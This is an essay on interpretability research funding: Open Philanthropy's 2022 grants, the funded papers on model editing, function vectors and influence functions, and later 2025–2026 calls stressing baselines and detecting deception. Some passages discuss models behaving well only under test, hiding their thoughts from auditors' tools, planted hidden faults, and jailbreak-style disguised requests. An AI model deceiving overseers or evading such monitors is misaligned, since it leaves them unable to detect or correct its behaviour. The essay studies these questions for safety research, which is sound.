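Researchers separately dispute whether large models also run a learning algorithm internally. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "1 becomes 2" and "2 becomes 4", followed by the number 3. A model that copies the answer from the most similar example will output 4, while one that fits a rule to the examples will output 6. But an output of 6 doesn't prove that the model learned the rule from the prompt, since it may have learned about doubling in training and recognised it in the examples. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to find an estimate of the rule in the model's activations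 and show that this estimate improves with each example and determines the answer.

Even that wouldn't be the mesa-optimization Olah feared, because fitting a rule to three numbers is a kind of optimisation with no goal beyond fitting those numbers. Olsson and colleagues said that in-context learning would be an obvious way for hidden optimisation to happen in future, whether or not it does today. Olah hoped that researchers would understand the process well enough either to rule out mesa-optimization or to recognise it and raise concern. Induction heads show that some in-context learning doesn't need mesa-optimization, but that is far from ruling it out in a large model.

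## Which projects were funded

Open Philanthropy made its awards in April 2022. Everyone it later listed under interpretability had a university post. Little of the published work that can be linked to them is the reverse engineering Olah had described. David Bau's group at Northeastern University edited and steered language models, and Roger Grosse worked on tracing a model's answers to its training data. Two other recipients studied how explanations of networks can mislead.

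### The recipients and the sums

The list of recipients has three versions. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) begins with Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid (spelled "MacDiarmind") and Kevin Wang. The surviving copy has no heading above these names, but the first four appear under interpretability in the later versions. By March 2024, Open Philanthropy had added Surya Ganguli of Stanford to the interpretability group, and MacDiarmid and Wang no longer appeared. The most recent version, Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), which the foundation updated in May 2025, adds Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel.

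| Names listed | First version, 2022 | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 (heading missing) | 5 | 6 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Enhancing human feedback | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 (heading missing) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for all directions** | **$14,459,002** | **$15,700,072** | **$16,604,737** |

The first list gives no institution for four people: MacDiarmid, Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor. None of them is on the later lists, and Open Philanthropy doesn't say why. All three versions introduce the names with "Recipients include", so a missing name doesn't mean that the person lost a grant.

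The pages omit individual grant sizes, project descriptions, the number of applicants, and the names of those rejected. The March 2024 total averages about $683,000 for each of the 23 listed recipients, but the actual grants may have varied a great deal. If all five interpretability recipients in that version had received the normal maximum of $1 million, their share would have been just under a third of the total, but it could have been far smaller.

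Belinkov is the only new name in the May 2025 version, and the total rose by $904,665. His grant may not be that size, because Open Philanthropy may also have changed other grants. The update also doesn't show when his support began. Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) had already announced that he and Bau had won Open Philanthropy funding for "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". They planned to trace and analyse what large language models know about the world, and hoped this would give people new ways to control unexpected capabilities. The announcement doesn't give the amount or identify the award.

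### Matching papers to grants

Researchers usually thank their funders at the end of a paper, and these acknowledgments are the best public evidence of what the money paid for. The clearest case is *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, by Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, which credits "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy". It appeared in October 2022, a month before Open Philanthropy next funded Bau, so the money almost certainly came from the April award.

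Meng and colleagues credit the same kind of grant in their earlier paper on locating and editing facts. They first posted that paper in February 2022, two months before the award, so the call can't have prompted the study, although the grant may have paid for later work on the paper.

Bau's paper on function vectors and a Belilovsky paper on feature visualization also acknowledge Open Philanthropy, without naming a grant. Belilovsky was on the April 2022 list, so that award is the most likely source. Bau had received a second grant by the time his paper appeared, so either grant could have funded it.

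Grosse and Fong both published relevant work after the award, but Open Philanthropy's lists don't connect it to their grants. The lists don't describe Ganguli's project either.

MacDiarmid and Wang are even harder to identify. The grants page gives no institution or project for either recipient. A researcher named Monte MacDiarmid worked on reverse engineering a network that solves mazes, and a Kevin Wang led the study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Either project would have suited Olah's section well, but Kevin Wang is a common name, and this evidence is too weak to credit the request with funding the GPT-2 study.

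### Editing thousands of facts at once

The method that made a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris edits one fact at a time, by changing a single weight matrix. Its side effects build up over thousands of edits. If each edit shifts the model's output for an unrelated subject by 0.01 in a random direction, 10,000 edits will typically shift it by about 0.01 × √10,000, or 1, which could be enough to change the answer.

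Bau, Belinkov and colleagues therefore calculated all the edits together and spread them over several layers. To choose the layers, they ran causal tracing as before, then again with the MLP layers at the restored position frozen in their noisy state. If restoring a clean activation raises the probability of the right answer by 0.3, but by only 0.05 with the MLP layers frozen, then 0.25 of that 0.3 increase depends on those layers. Freezing attention made little difference. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they chose layers 3 to 8.

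For each new fact, the method finds a pattern of activations that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights in each chosen layer so that together they produce that pattern. The change to one layer's weights is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys for all the new facts, R contains the changes in output that those keys should produce, and C again records which keys are common in ordinary text. The single-fact method makes the layer produce exactly the value the researchers want, while this one compromises between the new facts and the old ones. For example, with a single key of (1, 0) and a C with 0.1 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, the edit produces 1/1.1 of the desired change, or about 91%. A larger C would protect the old facts more but produce less of the desired change.

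The team compared several methods by writing 10,000 false facts into GPT-J.

| | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is paraphrased | Prefers the correct answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Single-fact method, repeated | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| Mass editing | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

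After 10,000 separate edits, the model scored at about chance level on all three measures. Fine-tuning added the new facts but badly damaged the model's performance on similar subjects. Mass editing worked much better, though the score on similar subjects still fell by almost ten percentage points. It also worked well on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, which gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 97.2% of cases.

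Some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, were harder to change than others. The edits still worked in only one direction.

This is closer to Olah's aims than most of the other work, because the researchers predicted what changing particular weights would do and were usually right. But Hase and colleagues' objection applies here too, so correct predictions don't prove that the model stores the fact in the chosen layers.

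### A vector that represents a task

Bau's lab also worked on in-context learning. Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model often continues with "small", though the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where a model represents the task itself.

1. They ran the model on many prompts that demonstrated one task and averaged each attention head's output at the end of the prompt.
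2. They ran it on similar prompts with the answers shuffled, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, big:", which no longer demonstrated the task.
3. During the shuffled run, they replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, then picked the heads with the largest average effect.

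If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.05 in the shuffled run and replacing a head's output raises it to 0.12, that head has an effect of 0.07. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues picked ten of the 448 heads. They added up the ten heads' average outputs for a task and called the result a function vector:

v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

They tested the vector by giving the model a word with no examples and adding v to its activations about a third of the way through the network. GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%, using 100 heads. These figures include only questions the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

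The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", with various words in place of x, GPT-J never produced the word's antonym within five tokens without the antonym vector, but did so 61.1% of the time with it.

Adding the vector in later layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow, rather than simply pushing the model towards certain words. But they didn't reverse engineer that computation.

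An auditor could try to identify the task a vector represents by converting the vector into the words it makes most likely. For the past-tense vector, these included "received" and "changed", which is a good clue, but for French translation they were nonsense. Even readable words can leave out most of what makes a vector work. When the team built a new antonym vector to match the original's 100 most likely words, its accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

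Some vectors could be combined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to repeat the first item, repeat the last item or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues used the vectors for these three tasks to make one for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last item:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

GPT-J was right 60% of the time with this vector, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples. But the same method failed for translating the last item into French, where accuracy was 6% with the vector and 45% with the examples. Tasks therefore combine like this only sometimes, so an auditor couldn't assume that an unfamiliar task is the sum of familiar ones.

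Function vectors add to Olsson and colleagues' account of in-context learning. The chosen heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would, but some don't behave like induction heads on other repetitive text, so copying is probably not the whole explanation. The result doesn't settle whether a large model also runs a hidden search, and Todd and colleagues said they had not fully explained how in-context learning works.

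### Tracing an answer to its training data

Grosse co-wrote *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which takes the opposite approach to Olah's. It describes reverse engineering circuits as "bottom-up" and its own method as "top-down", because that method starts with what a model does.

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Suppose training has settled on parameters θ, and someone gives the example z a small extra weight ε. The parameters change by approximately

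Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) measures how the error on z would change if each parameter increased slightly. H measures how the slope of the total error changes as the parameters move, and so how sharply the error on the rest of the data would rise if they changed.

The simplest model has one parameter, its guess at a number. If the training examples are 2, 4 and 6 and the error on each is half the squared difference, training settles on their average, 4. If we then add the example 10 with a weight of 0.1, the formula predicts that the guess will rise by 0.6 to 4.6, because the slope of the new example's error is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1. Retraining would give 4.55, so the formula gives a close estimate without retraining.

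Researchers can then calculate how the change in parameters would affect a particular answer from a language model. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and his colleagues applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Before this study, the largest models anyone had applied them to were image models with 300 million parameters.

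An auditor could use influence functions to investigate a strange answer. If a bank's assistant gives customers dangerous financial advice, the training documents that most influenced the answer might show whether the assistant is repeating one of them or generalising from many. But someone has to notice the advice first. Olah wanted interpretability to reveal failures that nobody had noticed, and influence functions have no obvious way to do that.

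### When explanations mislead

Fong worked on explanations that use concepts people have labelled in advance. For example, they might attribute a network's classification of a photograph as a bedroom to a bed and a lamp. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) questions several assumptions behind this approach. The explanations varied greatly with the labelled images the researchers used to produce them, so they are reliable only for images similar to those.

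Many of the concepts were also harder for a model to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain. If a network easily recognises bedrooms but can hardly detect headboards, it probably isn't using headboards to recognise bedrooms. Explanations based on such concepts can therefore make sense to a person but be wrong about how the network works.

Study participants struggled to identify concepts in images when there were too many to consider, and they preferred explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. Mechanistic work has the same problem. Even a correct list of the roughly 235 features active at each position in Haiku's transcoder would be too long for most people unless someone grouped or ranked the features first.

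Belilovsky's work concerned feature visualization, one of the Circuits researchers' main tools. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* that it can give a misleading picture of a network that someone has deliberately altered, and doubted that it could support complete mechanistic interpretations. This criticism applies less to the original curve detector study than to a quick survey of neurons, because Cammarata and colleagues also tested the neurons on drawn curves and read the weights. The problem is more worrying for an outside auditor, who may have to examine a model from a developer with something to hide.

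### How well the work fits the six requirements

None of these projects resembles the Circuits articles closely, although Bergal and Beckstead had expected most successful proposals to do so.

| Work | Maps parameters to an algorithm | Can discover unanticipated algorithms | Offers a path to full understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass editing | Partly, by treating some weights as a lookup table | No, the researcher supplies the facts | No, it covers one kind of simple fact |
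| Function vectors | No, it finds the heads involved but doesn't explain their weights | Partly, the mechanism was a surprise but the researchers chose the tasks | Not without an account of what the vector triggers |
| Influence functions | No, it connects answers to training data | No, though it may turn up unexpected documents | No |
| Concept explanations | No | No, people choose the concepts | No |
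| Reliability of feature visualization | No | It tests an existing tool | No, but it identifies an obstacle |

All five projects meet the requirement to work with standard networks. The two from Bau's lab are the most rigorous, because both changed the model and measured the effect. Those two and influence functions also scaled far beyond the circuits of the time, but they could do so because they explained the models in much less detail. Finding 100 attention heads in a model with 70 billion parameters is manageable, but Olah's first requirement describes the much larger job of explaining how the weights in those heads produce the function vector.

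Judged as safety research in general, the work looks better. Mass editing might help to correct a model, and the two studies of misleading explanations show mistakes that auditors could easily make. Olah's requirements were also meant for proposals, which may differ from the published papers. Those papers are only part of what the recipients produced. If MacDiarmid and Wang were the researchers their names suggest, two of the original six recipients worked much more in Olah's style. Open Philanthropy hasn't published the list of applicants, so it is impossible to say whether reviewers preferred these other approaches or received few good proposals for reverse engineering.

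### Further grants to Bau's lab

The call had allowed for further grants, and Bau's lab later received at least three. Open Philanthropy first recommended $562,128 over two years to Northeastern University for Bau's research on interpreting large language models, apparently in November 2022.

The second grant, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), was $116,072 for a postdoctoral position for Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth* and later led the auditing game with a hidden objective. The third and largest grant, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)*, was $1,095,017 over two years. The three grants total $1,773,217.

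These grants are the best evidence on the public pages of how staff judged any of the interpretability projects. They suggest that staff thought well of Bau's research, but the first came only about seven months after the original award, when his lab would have been due to submit just one progress report. It may therefore reflect confidence in Bau as much as results from the original grant. The lists and the pages for the later grants don't assess what the work achieved, and Karnofsky and Berger's review covered 2021, before any awards were made. The progress and final reports that every grantee had to submit would be much better evidence, but the grants pages don't include them.

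## Goals the section left unstated and what the 2025 call required

Staff could judge those progress reports only against stated goals, and the 2021 documents stated some goals more clearly than others. Olah named auditing as the purpose of the research but gave no way to measure it. Beckstead and Bergal asked about safety impact in the main call, so someone who read only Olah's section would miss that question. Other goals, such as doing better than simpler methods, appear in neither text. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) later made some of these goals conditions of funding.

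| Possible goal | Olah's section, 2021 | Main call and form, 2021 | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching unforeseen problems in an audit | Named in the summary, but no project had to try it | Mentioned as a benefit of interpretability | Hidden faults planted in models are an area of their own |
| Reducing risk | Argued for, but not one of the six requirements | Applicants had to explain it | Staff may ask applicants to explain it |
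| Comparison with simpler methods | Absent | Absent | Condition of eligibility in some areas |
| Shared benchmarks | Absent | Only for truthful AI | Preferred, and an area of their own |
| Share of behaviour to explain | Everything, for full understanding, but no figure for smaller projects | Absent | No figure |
| Who audits, and with what access | "Auditors" | Absent | Mostly in a separate call on evaluations |
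| Repair after discovery | Absent | Absent for interpretability | Steering and unlearning |
| Deadline for the research | None | None, though projects had a two-year limit | None |
| What would count as failure | Absent | Absent | Preference for studies of failure |
| Drawing academics into the field | Suggested starter projects | Anyone could apply | Start-up money for new academic labs |

### Auditing without an audit

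Olah's one-sentence summary ends with auditors catching unanticipated safety problems, and he mentioned audits again when discussing modules and polysemantic neurons in the text Bergal and Beckstead posted. But none of his six requirements involves an audit. An applicant could meet all six by explaining a circuit that nobody was worried about, as the curve detector team had done.

He also invited other projects that could catch unforeseen problems "or guarantee good behavior in unusual contexts", provided they met the same requirements. A project's eligibility therefore depended on whether it explained the weights, not on whether it caught faults.

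A small auditing game would not have been hard to set up. Someone could train ten small image networks, each with a hidden fault, such as calling a dog a cat whenever there is a red ball in the photograph. If an auditor who can read the weights finds eight of the faults in a week, and one who can only test the networks on photographs finds three, then reading the weights helped.

Olah also did not define his largest goal, a general method for understanding networks of any size and sophistication. He gave three definitions of a smaller goal, fully understanding one modern network, but wrote that even achieving this would leave researchers far from the larger one.

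### The impact question in the application form

Open Philanthropy asked applicants in all four directions its question about reducing risk. The organisers thought applicants should spend most of the project description on the planned steps and the outcome. But they wrote that it was important for the answers about impact to make sense, and added, "we will examine them critically".

For a project on circuits, such an answer needs three steps. The method has to carry over from the circuit to a larger model, it has to reveal something dangerous there, and the developer has to act on the finding. If a reviewer puts the chances of these steps at 50%, 30% and 50%, the chance of all three is 7.5%. That could still justify a grant, since the harm would be enormous, and spelling out the steps gives the reviewer specific claims to dispute.

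The funder did consider safety impact in 2021. The application form included a question about what people would learn or gain if the project went well, but none about what they would learn if it went badly. Staff may have raised this in follow-up questions or interviews, but applicants did not have to address it in writing.

### What neither text asked for

Applicants in interpretability did not have to compare their method with a simpler one, so a reviewer might not be able to tell whether a finding had required circuit analysis. They also had no shared benchmark. The nearest thing to a score in Olah's section is his rough count of the InceptionV1 neurons that researchers had reverse engineered.

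Olah also didn't specify how much of a behaviour a partial explanation should cover. The circuit for choosing between two names accounts for 87% of GPT-2 small's preference, and his requirements don't determine whether that is enough. The answer depends on whether the other 13% consists of scattered small effects or includes a rare exception that an auditor would need to know about.

The section also leaves unclear who the auditors are. They might be the developer's own staff, a regulator or an outside firm, and only the developer's staff would already have access to the weights. Open Philanthropy took up this access problem in a separate 2025 call on evaluations, which included better model access for external evaluators and "verifiable model auditing".

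Olah's opening argument partly addresses repair, since human feedback might fix an unforeseen problem once an auditor has found it. The bank, for example, could train its assistant on requests in Welsh. But a model that behaves well only under test would also behave well during the extra training, and training against the auditors' tool could teach the model to hide its thoughts, as Christiano warned.

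The two-year limit on grants does not indicate when auditors would need the results. In 2021 Beckstead and Bergal thought it plausible that AI would do most productive work "later this century". By 2025 Open Philanthropy's staff were writing that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. A method that takes 15 years to develop might be ready in time on the 2021 timeline, but would probably be late if human-level AI arrived within a decade.

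Drawing academics into the field is a borderline case of an unstated goal. Olah suggested starter projects and hoped that fully understanding one network would make society much more willing to invest in reverse engineering, but neither he nor the organisers made recruitment a goal that a project could be judged on. The field did grow, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind. These figures don't show how many of those researchers the 2021 call attracted.

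### How far an early field excuses the gaps

Olah left so much open because "at this stage" he wanted work that made generic progress towards mechanistic understanding. He offered his five safety questions only as examples of special interest.

A strict rule about baselines might have ruled out the curve detector study, because someone could probably have trained a classifier on labelled curves in an afternoon, and it might well have detected curves better. But the team wanted to know how InceptionV1 detects curves, and a separate classifier wouldn't have shown them that. Requiring benchmarks or a minimum coverage too soon could also have limited researchers to what they already knew how to measure.

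This defence justifies some omissions but is weak for others. Even in a young field, an applicant can explain in one paragraph what result would count against their approach. Christiano did this in his comments on the section, where he explained what would persuade him to put scale ahead of depth. The small test with planted faults would also have been feasible and would have given researchers some early evidence on the section's main claim.

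### What Open Philanthropy required in 2025

In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and had more available if it received enough good applications. That is about two and a half times the $15.7 million it had recommended through the 2021 call, although both sums cover much more than interpretability. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest instead of a full proposal.

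The 2025 call had 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency". Staff marked only one of the seven as a favourite: applying white-box techniques to practical problems. They explained that interpretability had so far found few real applications and had rarely outperformed black-box methods.

In its guide to the areas, Open Philanthropy said this work was eligible only if it included a comparison with the strongest white-box and black-box baselines. It suggested that applicants choose an objective, fix the data and model access that researchers may use, and test whether any white-box method, or any mixture of methods, beats the best black-box one. As a warning, the guide cited Durmus and colleagues, who used features from sparse autoencoders to reduce a model's bias and did no better than with carefully written prompts.

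Staff also preferred projects whose measurements other researchers could turn into reproducible benchmarks. They expected current techniques to fall short of many of the area's goals because the techniques' explanations were not faithful enough to the models, so they favored studies of failure too, such as why a technique had not worked on a particular task.

The condition was slightly different for activation monitoring, in which a probe is used to detect bad behaviour while a model is in use. If researchers have plenty of labelled examples, they should compare the probe with a model fine-tuned on the same labels. If they have few, they can compare it with a model that is simply instructed to look for the behaviour. A probe that performs worse than the baseline could still be worth having if the two together perform better than the baseline alone.

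Another favourite, in a different part of the call, is estimating how often a model will do something too rare for testers to see by sampling. This is closer to Olah's worry about failures that tests never trigger. One black-box method, importance sampling, tries inputs that are more likely to trigger the behaviour, then corrects for having chosen them. "Activation extrapolation" instead estimates the behaviour's probability from the pattern of the model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton had compared the two and found importance sampling better, but staff were still more excited about improving activation extrapolation, because it might work for behaviour too rare for importance sampling to find.

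They preferred tests on rare events that ordinary sampling can still measure. For example, if a failure happens once in a million cases, 10 million samples should contain about ten failures. Researchers can check the method's estimate against that count before trusting it on a failure that happens once in a trillion cases. But someone has to define the failure first, so this helps more with rare problems than with problems no one has thought of.

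The change since 2021 was partial. Staff still wanted people to fully reverse engineer a wider range of toy networks, and they cited the study of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues as an example of success. They suggested small models that update probabilities as evidence comes in or simulate a simple finite-state machine. These projects did not have to beat a black-box method, but applicants had to choose a network that was feasible to reverse engineer and likely to reveal something new about how networks work inside, ideally with some relevance to language models.

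By 2025, staff had become less keen on designing models that are easier to interpret. Olah had accepted this approach if the model performed as well as a normal one. The 2025 call only required the model to match the performance of the tiny Pythia-70m, but staff set a high bar for funding such proposals. They thought the idea's appeal was "out of proportion to its tractability", and said they might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals.

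### Rewriting a 2021 proposal for 2025

In 2021, a researcher studying how a language model refuses dangerous requests might have proposed to find the features that respond to danger, trace the weights from them to the words of a refusal, and edit some weights to test her explanation. To describe the project's impact, she would have written that auditors could use this circuit to see where refusals might fail.

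To qualify for the 2025 area on white-box techniques, she has to make that last claim the experiment.

| Part of the proposal | 2021 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Explain the refusal circuit | Find requests the model should refuse but answers |
| Resources | The model's weights | The weights, 10,000 test prompts and two weeks per team |
| Comparison | None | A language model that writes varied prompts, a simple probe for refusal, and combinations |
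| Measure | Share of refusals that the circuit reproduces | How many of 100 planted failures each team finds |
| What others can reuse | A description of the circuit | The models with planted failures, as a benchmark |
| If it goes badly | Not stated | Test whether the circuit still matches the model on unusual prompts |

Suppose the team using varied prompts finds 30 of the planted failures, the team with the circuit finds 24, and a team with both finds 42. The third team finds 12 more failures than the prompting team, but it uses two sets of resources, so the circuit may not account for all 12. If a prompting team with 20,000 prompts and four weeks finds 36, the circuit adds only 6.

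A low score could mean that the circuit misdescribes how the model handles strange prompts, in which case better reverse engineering could help. Or the circuit could be accurate but give little idea of which prompts would make the model fail, in which case a more accurate circuit wouldn't help find many more failures. The last row of the table is meant to distinguish these explanations.

The new version lacks some of what Olah wanted, because the researcher chose the behaviour in advance and could do well with only a crude account of the weights. If she mainly wants the complete algorithm, she would do better to apply under toy models. She could train a very small network to refuse some symbols and accept others, then explain every part of it, as long as she could argue that the result would teach people something new.

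### When simple probes beat sparse autoencoders

The best-known comparison of this kind came from Google DeepMind in March 2025, a few weeks before the call closed and probably too late to shape the rules. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step towards understanding models, they should already help with a task unrelated to interpretability. Shah, who in 2021 thought Olah's direction had the clearest path to impact, co-wrote the report.

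They chose to detect users asking for harmful help, including users who disguised the request. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which used different disguises. A training prompt might tell the model to play a role in a television show, while a test prompt might ask it to be an "evil confidant". The team also made harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as one that quoted a harmful request and asked only how many words it contained.

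A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in one layer, was nearly perfect even on the new disguises. A probe that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, it did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

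The team had hoped for the opposite because they thought a few meaningful features would capture what makes a request harmful, while a probe with access to the full activations might learn accidental patterns in the training data. They then trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These also did worse on the new disguises, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information.

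An autoencoder can lose important information and still look accurate. Suppose the activations are (10, 1), and the second number represents harmful intent. An autoencoder that reconstructs them as (10, 0) preserves 100/101 of their squared size, or about 99%, but loses the harmful intent entirely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on artificial data with known features, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

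Smith and colleagues' one positive result was that the autoencoder's features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team's correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. The team thought simpler methods would probably have found the problem with more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports this, because simple baselines gave similar results in searches for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the Smith and Kantamneni studies, though, so the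 two aren't fully independent.

This evidence counts against sparse autoencoders but not against looking inside models, since the winning probe also uses activations. It is even less relevant to unforeseen problems, because nobody can label examples of them to train a probe. The autoencoder did reveal the brackets, which were a small unforeseen problem.

Smith and colleagues drew only a limited conclusion, because the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could have been working properly. They said their results alone would not have been enough to change direction, but other groups had found similar problems with steering and with removing knowledge from models. They gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained behaviour.

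### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Later that year, the Google DeepMind team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announcing a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a later goal and can be tested on today's models, and it urged others to do the same. For example, detecting harmful requests in new disguises could be a proxy for detecting a model that hides its intentions.

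Google DeepMind also recommended "method minimalism", in which researchers first try prompting, steering, using a simple probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and design a new method only if these fail. It still supported curiosity-driven work, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the example of Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simple steering had been more effective than complex methods. The example supports his case well because the task matters for safety and the model's answers alone could not show whether it recognised the tests. According to Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead, and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

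Defenders of basic research replied that usefulness is the wrong early test. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and could consider only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a fair objection to demanding applications, but Newton could test his theory on the orbits of planets without an application in mind. A funder could also ask circuit researchers to predict the effect of changing a weight.

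*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that interpretability researchers do the extra work of explaining a model, then compete with black-box methods that don't require it, so only the work that scores best on the metric survives. Suppose a baseline catches 75% of deceptive answers. One team explains how the model produces them but catches only 70%, while another adjusts a probe until it catches 78% and can't say why it works. A funder who looks only at the score will choose the second team, even if the first has learned more that applies to the next model.

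This is a real risk when only the score matters. Open Philanthropy reduced it in 2025 by accepting mixtures of methods and by funding work on toy models without such a contest. Despite the objection, researchers who claim a practical benefit still need to make the comparison, and Olah's case for interpretability rested on the practical benefit of catching safety problems.

### What funders asked for in 2026

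Two of Coefficient Giving's 2026 calls concerned other subjects. One, a *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, had a January deadline. The other, described in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), offered $10 million to $30 million for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances. The funder may be planning more technical work, because fellows on a MATS research training programme might write a section of a future request for proposals, according to the advertisement *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Their mentor, the programme officer Jake Mendel, lists interpretability among his subjects.

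Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, ran a pilot call on interpretability, with a deadline of 26 May 2026 and grants of $300,000 to $1 million. It wanted methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it, and that outperform baselines with no access to the weights. This goes beyond Open Philanthropy's 2025 condition, which applicants could meet even if their methods lost the comparison. But Schmidt Sciences also invited some negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering based on interpretability.

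The 2025 call's basic definition of deception, a contradiction between what a model says and what it represents as true, is close to the first of Olah's two definitions. The call also counts behaviour such as leaving out information the model knows to be relevant, so it would cover a seller who mentions only a damaged car's good points. Its scope is narrow in other ways. General-purpose auditing techniques don't qualify unless the project also measures their effect on deception, and neither do new ways of training sparse autoencoders. Perfectly reverse engineering a harmless circuit could have satisfied Olah's six requirements but would be out of scope for the 2025 call.

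In a separate 2026 call on trustworthy AI, Schmidt Sciences listed common reasons why proposals were not competitive. Some offered a benchmark without a credible argument that it measured the right thing, and some promised to "explore" a subject without naming experiments or baselines. Others did not say what people would learn if the project failed, which the 2021 form did not ask.

Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *AI Interpretability*, also describes a competition between red teams and blue teams. The blue teams have to use interpretability tools to reveal deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance. This tests Olah's claim about auditors more directly than any of his requirements did, although the blue teams will know they are looking for deception.
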